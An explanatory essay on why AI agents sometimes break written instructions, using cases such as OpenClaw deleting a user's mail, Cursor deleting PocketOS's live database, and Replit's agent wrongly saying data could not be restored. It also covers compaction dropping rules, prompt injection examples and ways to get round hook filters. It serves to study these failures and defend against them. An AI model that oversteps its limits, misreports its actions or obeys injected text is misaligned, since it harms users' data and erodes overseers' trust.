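# Relying on written instructions that AI agents usually, but not always, follow

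## What a written constraint is and why an AI agent can break it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run commands, send email or edit files as well as produce text. Operators, the people and companies that deploy agents, limit them largely through written constraints, which are rules in ordinary language given to the model, such as "do not delete anything until I approve". Agents follow written constraints most of the time, and operators come to rely on them. An agent commits a breach when it does something that the rule forbids or that goes beyond what the instruction authorised.

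One widely reported breach involved OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes orders through messaging apps. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using it in February 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, it was partway through archiving old mail from some of her accounts when she asked it to check one more inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting without her approval. *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* (Landymore) recounts the messages that followed. OpenClaw announced that it would trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. Yue wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept deleting. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was running on and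 killed its processes. By then the agent had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

Yue took the precaution of trying the agent on a small "toy" list of unimportant mail before giving it her whole inbox (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). This went well for weeks, and she later wrote that she "got overconfident". The trial was real evidence of how the agent handled a small inbox but poor evidence of how it would handle a large one, because the large inbox set off a process, explained below, that by Yue's account the small one never had.

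### How a rule reaches the model

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible token (a word or a piece of one) is to come next. Software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. Developers turn the model into an agent by adding a harness, the software that gives it tools, manages its text and controls when it must ask permission. The harness includes descriptions of the available tools in that text. When the model outputs a correctly formatted request, such as one to delete message 4102, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

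That running text is the context, and it is all the model has to work from within a session. Its maximum length is the context window. The context begins with the system prompt, which is text from the developer or operator that the harness supplies in every session. Many harnesses also copy in a project instruction file, a plain text file stored with the work that holds the user's lasting preferences and rules, such as "never touch the billing folder". The rest of the context is the user's messages, the agent's own earlier output, and whatever the tools have returned, which may be web pages, error logs or a thousand emails.

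A written constraint can enter at any of these points. Yue's was seven words in a chat message, in a context that was filling up with mail. Wherever the rule appears, it affects the agent only by changing the probabilities of the tokens that follow. Developers train models so that instructions have a strong effect on those probabilities, which is why agents usually comply. But no separate part of the model checks each action against the rule. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C makes the general point that a model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data and only ever predicts the next token.

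### How a rule fails with no attacker present

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, gathered 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions. They used these cases and earlier research to list fourteen pressures that can lead an agent to do this. Twelve of them are ordinary features of work that involve no malice, such as vague wording or a tempting shortcut, and these twelve include most of the failures described below.

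The simplest cause is sampling, in which software picks each token at random in proportion to the model's probabilities, as it normally does. Suppose that, with a given inbox and a given rule, the model puts 98% on a continuation that asks for approval and 2% on one that deletes. About one run in fifty will then delete, on the same input. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, had four models answer 200 questions ten times each, with three simple tools for searching, reading and answering. On average, an agent took between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions over ten identical runs, depending on the model. The randomness is controlled by a setting called temperature. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token, but commercial services still give varying output, according to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

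*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents in its tests mostly chose the same tools in the same order from run to run (a mean similarity of 0.87 on a scale to 1) but varied more in the arguments they gave those tools (0.69). The variation in arguments had no measurable effect on whether the agents completed their tasks. But it can affect whether an agent follows a rule about what it may touch, because that often depends entirely on the argument. For example, the same delete command can point at a test folder or at the real one.

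The goal of finishing a task can also lead an agent to break a rule. In one of the tests by Zhang and colleagues, a user asked an agent running Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to find this quarter's target figure in its workspace. The agent listed the computer's running processes, searched the home directory outside the workspace and read a private finance file there. Each step made some sense as a way to look for the figure. Yue's request was similar because Yue's agent was already archiving mail in other accounts, and a single clause distinguished this inbox from those.

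An agent can also break a rule that is in front of it. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), a collection of cases from the English and Welsh accountants' institute, describes how the coding agent Cursor deleted data belonging to PocketOS, a company that makes car rental software, in nine seconds while the company's founder watched. When asked why, the agent recited a rule from its standing instructions against running destructive commands unless the user requests them, and said it had broken every principle it had been given. That rule refers to commands in git, a program that keeps versions of code, so whether it covers a company's database is a matter of interpretation.

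An instruction rarely spells out its limits, so the agent has to infer them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who lets an agent diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the correct fix, but it also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, because nobody had told it not to post. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) saw agents overstep on harmless tasks too, deleting unrelated files or wiping an old backup of credentials. The agents did this far more often when the researchers removed the sentence stating what they were allowed to do. An agent can break even a clear boundary if it misjudges what lies inside it. In *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, Cross (2026) mentions a user who told Anthropic's coding agent to change only a test copy of a project. The copy contained a Windows link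 from one folder to another, and the agent deleted roughly 48,000 of the real files.

Sometimes there is disagreement about whether an agent broke a written constraint. In another of the tests by Zhang and colleagues, a user asked an agent to send a list of performance dates to a booking agent, and it also sent the venues, the cities and the ticket tier. A human reviewer called that a breach, but the AI model that scored the test did not. Software can check a permission without this kind of judgment, but anyone who counts breaches of a written rule has to decide what the rule allows.

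Two rules may also conflict. A standing setting might tell an agent to file receipts automatically, while today's message tells it to move nothing, and the model has to weigh one against the other. Yue suspected something similar had happened to her. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that before the incident she had gone through OpenClaw's instruction files and deleted every line she could find that told the agent to be proactive. "Maybe I missed something", she wrote, and said she had not yet worked that part out.

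Her main explanation, though, was that the rule had dropped out of the context altogether. When a session nears the limit of the context window, the harness asks a model to summarise the work so far, discards the old text and continues from the summary. Engineers call this compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined what such summaries leave out in 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents. Users had stated 269 constraints before a compaction, and the next summary kept 81% of them. Instructions about what not to do or touch were lost 36.8% of the time, compared with 6.2% for descriptions of what to build. An AI model did the scoring, and a second model from another developer put the overall loss at 24.5% instead of 19%.

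Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue, and an agent can continue without a prohibition. Completed work also leaves traces in files that the agent can reread, whereas a rule typed into the chat exists nowhere else. Repeated summarizing makes the loss worse. On a programming test with three rules against cheating, the first summary lost about one rule on average and the tenth about two, even though the summary instructions explicitly asked for constraints to be kept. Claude Opus 4.6 lost about half a rule per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex lost nearly all three. Where the operator puts the rule also matters, because the harness used in the study restores the whole system prompt beside each new summary but does not restore the user's earlier messages.

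*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of such a loss in a staged version of Yue's inbox. An agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, had to review a mailbox and suggest deletions under the rule "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, when it received a message such as "continue" that did not authorise deletion, it deleted mail in 30 sessions. These included 28 of the 75 sessions in which the summary had lost the rule, and 2 of the 25 in which the summary had kept it. When the researchers repeated the rule in the first message after the summary, the agent still deleted mail in 13 of 100 sessions, so losing the text explains much of the failure here but not all of it. The model is well short of the best available in late 2026, so the mechanism is more likely to apply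 to other agents than the exact rates are.

When Yue asked OpenClaw afterwards whether it remembered her instruction, it replied that it did and that it had violated it. This reply doesn't disprove her explanation. Her question mentioned the instruction again, and the agent replied with that question in its context, so the reply doesn't show what was in the context during the deletions. According to Windows Central, OpenClaw also told her that it had saved the need for approval in its memory as a hard rule. That rule is also a written constraint and can fail in the same ways.

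### Planted text and file permissions

Attackers can make rules fail on purpose. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read. David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains a concealed line telling the screening system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. In a real case described by Krebs on Security (2026), an attacker put an instruction to install a package into the title of a bug report, which was read by an agent working for the makers of the coding assistant Cline. The attack led to unwanted copies of OpenClaw on thousands of computers. Prompt injection is a field of its own, but it matters here because it exploits the same weakness that makes rules fail by accident. The model receives everything as text, and any of that text can change what it produces next. Rules would therefore still fail sometimes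 even if every attack were stopped. In matched pairs of tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure than under planted instructions.

A file permission, unlike a written instruction, is an enforced limit: ordinary software outside the model imposes it, and it holds whatever the model outputs. When a program asks the operating system to delete a file, the system checks whether the program has the right to do so and blocks the deletion if it does not. If Yue had given OpenClaw an account that could read her mail but not change it, the agent could not have deleted anything, even after losing her instruction. Killing the process finally saved the rest of her inbox because, like a permission and unlike her three messages, it did not depend on the model following instructions. But permissions are blunt. They can forbid all deletion, but they cannot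 express "delete only what I would not miss", and operators write rules in ordinary language largely because so many of the rules they want are of this kind.

People draw three conclusions from this. Some consider written constraints a real safeguard, though imperfect like most others, because a rule that an agent nearly always follows prevents nearly all of the harm it is meant to prevent. Others say that a rule shouldn't count as a limit if it can be lost when the agent's context is summarized, or broken because the model's output is partly random. They think operators should rely only on limits that software enforces outside the model. A third group agrees that the rules mostly work but thinks this is dangerous, because the supervisor who is supposed to notice and stop wrong actions gradually stops looking. The three groups disagree on questions that evidence can inform: how often current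 agents break written rules, whether the rates measured in tests hold in everyday use, and how closely people keep watching an agent that almost always follows its instructions.

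## The case for treating written constraints as a real safeguard

People who regard written constraints as a real safeguard judge them by how much harm they prevent. Suppose an agent with no rule about deletion would wrongly delete something on 300 of every 1,000 occasions when deleting is possible and tempting. A written rule that cuts this to 20 prevents 93% of the wrongful deletions, and the remaining 20 are no reason to do without it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* makes this argument for a related safeguard, a language model that screens the actions of the company's coding agent and "doesn't need to be flawless to be valuable". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its GPT-6 Astra model, calls alignment (training a model to behave as intended) "the primary lever" against misbehaviour and describes monitoring as an additional layer.

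The agent in this example follows the rule on 98% of risky occasions. That figure by itself doesn't measure the rule's effect, since an agent without the rule might have left the files alone anyway. Written limits do seem to change behaviour, since the agents that Qu and colleagues tested overstepped far more often without them. The calculation also gives every breach equal weight. If one of the 20 remaining deletions destroys the company's only database, the rule has prevented most of the breaches but perhaps little of the harm.

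### Limits that only language can state

Permissions are too coarse to enforce many of the limits that operators care about, because ordinary software can only check facts it can look up, such as which account is asking for which file. An agent applying the rule "do not share this with people who need not know" has to work out what the document contains, what each recipient is working on and whether the document is relevant to that work. An operator could approximate the rule with a list of approved recipients, but a colleague may need a contract's delivery dates and not its prices, so the list would either block legitimate work or allow disclosures that the operator wanted to prevent.

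Limits on what an agent says are even harder to enforce with ordinary software. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a maths tutor that must help without giving away the answer. When a student asks it to solve x² + 2x + 1 = 0, the tutor may point out that the left side equals (x+1)(x+1) and ask what value of x makes this zero, but it may not write "x = −1". A filter could block that exact text, but the tutor could still give the answer in other words.

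Even software that screens an agent's actions often relies on written rules. Auto mode, the screening system in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, comes with more than twenty rules about what to block, including one against sending data to a service the user never specified. Applying that rule requires interpreting the conversation, so Anthropic uses a language model to do it. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for hooks, which are checks that the harness runs at fixed moments, such as just before a tool call. Some hooks run ordinary code, and others use a model to make a judgment. The harness always runs the hook, but when a model makes the judgment, the result depends on how it interprets the text it is given.

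Enforced limits also take work to maintain. A sandbox is an environment where an agent can run commands without reaching the rest of the computer or the network. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. A configuration mistake can remove the limit altogether. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models could reach the internet because another company's test environment was misconfigured.

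A written rule takes only a sentence, but adding more sentences can make an agent follow the rules less closely. Anthropic advises users to keep the project instruction file under 200 lines because irrelevant lines weaken adherence to the ones that matter. It also warns that Claude generally follows instructions less strictly as users append more of them to the system prompt.

These arguments show why operators need written constraints, but not that agents will follow them. People who hold this view point to training as the reason to expect that agents will.

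### How developers train models to rank instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, proposed training models to give some instructions priority over others. It argued that attacks on models often succeeded because the models gave text from strangers the same priority as the developer's instructions. In the paper's ranking, the system message comes first, then the user's messages, and text returned by tools comes last. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction when it fits with the higher-ranked ones. Otherwise the model should ignore the instruction, or refuse if it cannot continue without following it.

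The researchers created two kinds of training examples. For instructions that fit together, they had a model split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels of authority, and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the highest level. For instructions that conflict, they had a model write system messages containing rules such as "never give legal advice", followed by user messages meant to trick a model into breaking them. The correct answer was usually the one the model would have given without seeing the trick.

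Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples improved its resistance to system message extraction by 63%, and to kinds of attack left out of the training data by up to 34%. Training worked much better than describing the ranking in the system message, which suggests that an operator can't get the same effect just by writing a better prompt. However, the trained model became more likely to refuse some harmless requests that looked like attacks.

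OpenAI's later version has four ranks: system, developer, user and tool. The system rank now belongs to the company that provides the model, and the developer rank to whoever builds an application on it. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026) defines correct behaviour by starting with all possible responses and working down the ranks, keeping only the responses that satisfy each rank's instructions. If none of the remaining responses satisfy a rank's instructions, the model ignores those instructions and keeps the set as it was.

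They train the model by reinforcement learning, in which it produces responses and the training makes high-scoring ones more likely:

1. A language model writes a task with a high-ranked instruction, such as "Only answer 'Yes' or 'No'", and a gap for a lower-ranked message. It also writes a short program that checks whether a response obeys the instruction.
2. A second model, the attacker, fills the gap with a message meant to cause a breach. It tries the message on the current version of the model in training, sees the result and revises the message, up to a fixed number of attempts.
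3. The model in training responds to the finished task several times, and the program scores each response.
4. The training adjusts the model towards the responses that passed. As the model improves, the attacker has to find harder attacks.

The researchers keep the tasks simple so that a model fails because it ranked the instructions badly, not because it lacked ability. They score with a program because a model in training can learn to exploit an AI judge's mistakes. They also include harmless requests that look forbidden, and count refusing them as a failure. When they left these requests out, the model's average score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95% to 83%.

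With the full training, GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of resistance rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Paid human attackers succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2%. The model became slightly worse in ordinary use, and its win rate against an older OpenAI model in chat comparisons fell from 71% to 66%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports even higher scores. The model resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override higher-ranked instructions. Its resistance to malicious instructions in outside material rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so attacks succeeded about one eighteenth as often as before. These figures are strong evidence that training can raise adherence, but they come from tests in which someone is trying to make one source of instructions override another.

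Ranking instructions by source doesn't settle which should take priority in the case of Summer Yue's inbox, because Yue gave the agent both the goal of tidying mail and the rule against acting without approval. Under Guo and colleagues' instructions for checking responses, the later of two equally ranked instructions replaces the earlier one. This would have favoured Yue's rule, but only while the rule was still in the context.

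OpenAI also tested its models on something closer to everyday work, a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a much smaller improvement than the one on planted instructions, though the two measures aren't directly comparable. The system card's change log also includes the warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

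Developers can also train specifically against the worst breaches. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a five-level instruction hierarchy and gives more severe violations more weight in training. This partly answers the objection that an agent with a high adherence rate may still commit the most harmful breaches.

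### Whether the training carries over

Developers can't train a model on every rule an operator might write, so good behaviour has to carry over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic using fictional scenarios in which an agent could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts of a model behaving well in very similar scenarios reduced the rate only to 15%. When the responses in the training data also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more data to about 1%.

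A very different set of training examples worked just as well with one twenty-eighth as much data. In these, the model advised users who faced a dilemma, for example because they could reach a reasonable goal by getting around oversight. The model took no actions and faced no dilemma itself. The quality of the advice made a large difference. The researchers normally had Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. When they skipped this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

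In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, though this material was also very different from the tests. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that such documents also affect what a model learns from later training. Two models given identical later training could adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended behaviour they had first been trained on.

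But Kutasov and colleagues found that training on close copies of the test scenarios improved the test results without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. This weakens the claim that operators can rely on a measured adherence rate, because a developer who trains on the test can raise the rate without making the agent much safer.

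In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude, working autonomously, found training methods that improved models' scores on benchmarks for ten kinds of failure, including privacy violations, without reducing their capabilities. Claude was trying to improve scores on those benchmarks, so the gains are weaker evidence about other situations.

Later accounts from Anthropic are less encouraging. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions real incidents, including AI systems trying to cover up actions they were not supposed to take. Anthropic attributes the unauthorised access to computer systems partly to its models' willingness to take harmful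 actions while pursuing a narrow task. That willingness is also one of the ordinary reasons agents break written rules.

Kutasov and colleagues show that training can carry over, but Lindsey's account suggests that developers shouldn't expect it to. The behaviour Kutasov and colleagues tested also differs from what most written constraints cover. A model can recognise that blackmail is wrong without any instruction, but it can't work out from general ethics that it should stay out of the billing folder. Better ethical reasoning may make an agent more careful about such rules, but these experiments didn't test that.

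### Adding a second check

A written constraint doesn't have to prevent every breach if another safeguard can stop the ones that remain. Suppose an agent follows a rule on 95% of risky occasions, so that it breaks the rule 50 times in 1,000. If a separate check stops 90% of those breaches, five get through, or 0.5% of occasions. In general, if the agent follows the rule on a share a of occasions and the check stops a share c of breaches, the share of occasions that end in an unstopped breach is (1 − a) × (1 − c). In the example, a third layer that stopped 90% of the remaining breaches would reduce that share from 0.5% to 0.05%.

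Multiplying the rates this way assumes that the layers fail independently, but situations confusing enough to mislead the agent may also mislead the check. The catch rate usually comes from a set of test breaches, and the breaches that a particular agent commits may be harder to catch.

For example, suppose 80% of the test breaches were obvious and the check caught 98% of them, while the other 20% were ambiguous and it caught 58%. Its overall catch rate is 90%. But a well-trained agent rarely commits obvious breaches. If it commits 50 breaches in 1,000 occasions and 40 of them are ambiguous, the check will miss about 17. Uncaught breaches would then occur on 1.7% of occasions, instead of the 0.5% expected from a 90% catch rate.

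The results for auto mode suggest that this happens. In auto mode, a Claude model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed tool calls, then decides whether to block each action before it runs. Anthropic found that this check missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send sensitive data elsewhere, but 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for them could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it provides little evidence about breaches that nobody noticed.

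In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. One user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the check treated this as permission for a force-push, a command that can overwrite the project's shared history. An agent that tries to force-push after such a request has probably misread it the same way.

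To make the agent and the check less likely to fail together, Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the check, so that the agent can't persuade it that an action is safe. Anthropic also hides tool output, where attackers can plant instructions. The check performed worse on the real cases when it was given both kinds of text.

Guo and colleagues used a second copy of the agent's model to review its responses. Human attackers succeeded on 11.7% of tasks against the trained model alone, and on 7.1% with the review. A review that stopped nine in ten of the successful attacks would have cut the rate to about 1.2%. The attackers could keep revising their messages, and made 43 attempts per task on average, so the same check might do better in ordinary work.

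Either people or permissions can serve as a second check on the agent. How many errors people catch depends on how closely they keep watching. Permissions are less likely to fail at the same moments as the agent, because they apply no matter how the agent has interpreted the user's request.

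## The case that only limits enforced outside the model count

People who work in computer security often regard a written constraint as a request that the agent will probably follow. If something must never happen, they say, the operator has to make it impossible by means that the model's output can't affect. A high adherence rate isn't enough, because an agent that follows a rule on 99.9% of risky occasions has a 63% chance of breaking it at least once in 1,000 occasions, assuming the occasions are independent. Averages are even less reassuring when an attacker can keep rewording a planted instruction until one version works.

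### Advice from a security agency and a developer

David C argues along these lines in the December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, comparing prompt injection with an older attack called SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into something like a web form, and the database runs them. Engineers can prevent this by sending the visitor's text to the database separately from their own command, so the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation. David C therefore thinks developers may never fully prevent prompt injection, and should treat the model as "inherently confusable" and limit the damage it can do when confused.

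The worst case to plan for is an attacker who can directly use every tool the agent has. The post recommends defending against this mainly with deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary software that applies fixed rules without using a language model. Filters for suspicious phrases are a poor substitute because attackers can always rephrase. If the system can't tolerate the remaining risk, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs".

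The post also repeats a rule from an online discussion that a model processing text from someone should have no more privileges than that person has. Under this rule, the agent that read bug reports for Cline's makers could have done only what a stranger filing a report could do. But the rule would also block useful work. Summer Yue's agent was reading mail from other people, most of whom had no right to delete anything from her inbox, so it could not have done the tidying she wanted.

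David C writes about attacks, but deterministic safeguards also limit accidents. OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra show that training has made successful attacks much rarer in the year since he gave this advice. This is consistent with his post, in which he expected developers to reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

Anthropic gives similar advice about its own product, Claude Code, in *How Claude remembers your project*. It describes the contents of CLAUDE.md, the project instruction file, as "context, not enforced configuration". Claude Code passes the file to the model as a user message, and Anthropic does not guarantee strict compliance, especially with vague or conflicting instructions. Anthropic tells users to use a hook if they need to block an action regardless of what Claude decides.

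Moving a rule from the chat into this file keeps it from being dropped in a summary, which Yue believed had happened to hers. Claude Code rereads the project's main instruction file from disk after compaction. But the agent can still break the rule while its text is in the context.

Anthropic advises companies to put blocked commands, forbidden file paths and sandboxing in settings that the harness enforces. Code style and reminders about data handling and compliance go in the instruction file. So a company that follows this advice still depends on written rules for some serious risks, such as leaks of customer data.

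### How a hook blocks a command

Anthropic's *Hooks reference* works through an example in which the agent proposes `rm -rf /tmp/build`, a command that deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation:

1. The model outputs a request to run the command. Before running it, the harness looks for hooks that apply to this kind of tool call.
2. A filter matches commands that use `rm`, the delete command, so the harness starts a short script and passes it the full text of the request.
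3. The script searches the command for "rm -rf", finds it, and returns the decision "deny" with a reason.
4. The harness blocks the command and adds the reason to the agent's context, and the agent continues from there.

The model is not involved in the check. If the script finds nothing, it returns no decision and the harness continues with its usual permission checks.

This example also illustrates two common objections to enforced limits. The first is that they are coarse. Programmers routinely delete temporary folders like `/tmp/build`, and the script blocks that just as it would block deleting a year's work. The second is that they miss methods nobody anticipated. `rm -fr` does the same thing as `rm -rf`, but the script wouldn't detect it, and the filter wouldn't start the script at all for `find build -delete`. Someone could add both commands, but an agent can also delete files through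 a program it writes itself. It may well try another method after a refusal, because its task is unfinished.

Anthropic calls the hook's filter "best-effort" and recommends permission rules for anything that users must firmly allow or deny. But permission rules for commands also match text, so a rule against `git push`, which uploads code, misses the equivalent `git -C . push`. Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program" and recommends a sandbox for limits that don't depend on a command's wording. The University of Vermont notes in its guidance that an agent can reach the same file through the harness's own tools or through a command, and that a control on one route doesn't automatically cover the other.

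### Narrow credentials and rules about order

An operator can also set the limit at the service the agent uses. A read-only account, for example, would have protected Yue's inbox. A program identifies itself to an online service with a token, a string of characters that works like a key, and the service refuses anything the token doesn't allow. To get around this, the agent would need to find another token.

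Some rules concern the sequence of actions, such as checking a customer's identity before opening an order. A permission that only allows or forbids opening orders can't express this. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system called Agent-C that lets developers write such rules in a small formal language. In their example, the agent may open an order only if it has successfully looked up the customer by email and the order exists and belongs to that customer.

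Agent-C keeps a record of every tool call and its result. When the model proposes a new call, a solver (a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true) checks whether the record would still satisfy the rules with that call added. If not, Agent-C blocks the call and has the model generate another.

The researchers tested this on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. Conformance with the policies on tool use rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks the agents completed within policy rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. The 100% comes from the check and doesn't depend on how good the model is, though newer models may do better without the check.

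However, it means only that the agents never broke the formal rules, which may differ from what the operator intended. One of the shop's policies allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. Kamath and colleagues' formal version accepts the original method or any other whose name contains "gift_card". Someone else's gift card would pass, so the rule still allows a version of the fraud it is supposed to prevent, unless the refund tool has its own check.

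### The PocketOS deletion

An AI agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a car rental software company, in nine seconds. The company had relied on written rules where an enforced limit could have saved it. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in the staging environment, a test version of the company's software, when it encountered a mismatched credential. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at the hosting company Railway. It found a token in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a single deletion request. The volume held the live database. The next morning, customers arrived at rental businesses that had no record of their bookings.

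In its later explanation, the agent quoted an order never to guess, apparently from PocketOS's project rules, and the rule about destructive git commands. Neither mentions databases, volumes or tokens, and a rule that did might have helped. But the agent also wrote that it had thought the volume was a staging one. If so, even a clear rule against deleting live data might not have stopped it.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete volumes. He also says customers had no way to restrict what a token could do. Abdelwahab disputes this in Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers could already limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, but this token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway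 didn't make the right choice obvious.

A token limited to the staging environment could not have deleted the live volume. But the token was for managing domains, and if those belonged to the live service, it would have needed access to the live environment. Limiting it to the live environment might not have prevented the deletion, because these limits control where a token works, not which actions it allows. Railway offered more detailed permissions, but through a login system designed for other companies' apps.

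According to Crane, the deletion also erased the volume's backups, because Railway stored them in the volume itself, and the newest copy PocketOS could recover was three months old. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the older interface that the agent used deleted the volume at once. Railway recovered the data within days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway probably used the disaster backups it keeps at another site. It has since extended the 48-hour delay to the interface the agent used.

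| What PocketOS had | Enforced alternative | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules against guessing and destructive git commands | A check that blocks any command containing Railway's deletion request | Stops this command, if someone thought of it in advance |
| A token for the whole account, in a file the agent could read | A token limited to the staging environment | Railway refuses the request |
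| Immediate deletion through the older interface | A 48-hour delay on all deletions | The agent deletes the volume, but PocketOS can undo it |
| Recent backups in the same volume | A daily copy that the agent's credentials can't reach | PocketOS loses about a day of data at most |

The delay and the separate copy make the deletion recoverable, though they don't prevent it. They also partly answer the objection about unforeseen routes, because nobody has to predict which command the agent will use as long as it can't reach the copy or cancel the delay. But this only works for harm that people can reverse, and a backup doesn't help when an agent has emailed a confidential file to the wrong person.

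### Why the agent's confession explains little

The agent could have written much the same apology whether the deletion came from a misread rule, a mistaken belief about the volume or an unlucky random choice of tokens. Crane treats the reply as a confession that puts the agent's failure "on the record, in writing", and it does read like one. But AI systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the conversation in front of them, as Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out. Crane asked for an explanation after the deletion, and the model produced a plausible one.

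Parts of the reply can still be useful because people can check them against other records. Crane says the rules the agent quoted are consistent with Cursor's published prompt and his own project's rules, and Railway has confirmed the deletion request. Nobody can similarly check the agent's statement that it guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

Another agent's account of its own mistake was wrong on an important point. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent made by Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent told him he couldn't restore the data with a rollback. According to Fortune, Lemkin then recovered the data himself. The agent also said it had panicked, but that statement is no more reliable as evidence of why it acted.

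### Other deletions and how people recovered the data

Replit's agent deleted the database during what Lemkin called a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any changes to live systems. Since the agent could still do this, the freeze was evidently an instruction rather than an enforced limit. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and starting to build a mode in which the agent can only plan.

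Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course site DataTalks.Club, responded similarly after Claude Code deleted the site's live database in March 2026. He added backups in more places, daily tests of restoring them, and deletion protection in the systems that run it. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, notes that none of his precautions involved changing the agent.

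In September 2026, an agent followed a Windows link out of a test copy and deleted about 48,000 files. The user's instruction, as Cross quotes it, was clear: "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original". The incident shows why it matters where a limit applies. A hook that checked whether each path began with the test folder's name would probably have allowed the deletions, because the links were inside that folder. If the agent's account had not had permission to change the originals, Windows would have refused the deletions, because it checks permissions on the files a link points to.

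SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the agent also damaged the project's git history beyond recovery, and that other developers criticised the lack of a remote backup. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, the details come from a single Reddit post that has since been deleted, so the case is better as an illustration than as evidence of how often this happens.

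In November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes. While he was at lunch, it deleted his autumn syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. Cross reports that Baude restored everything from Dropbox's version history, which Claude couldn't reach. It isn't clear whether Claude misread the request or its tools malfunctioned, but the version history would have let him recover the files either way.

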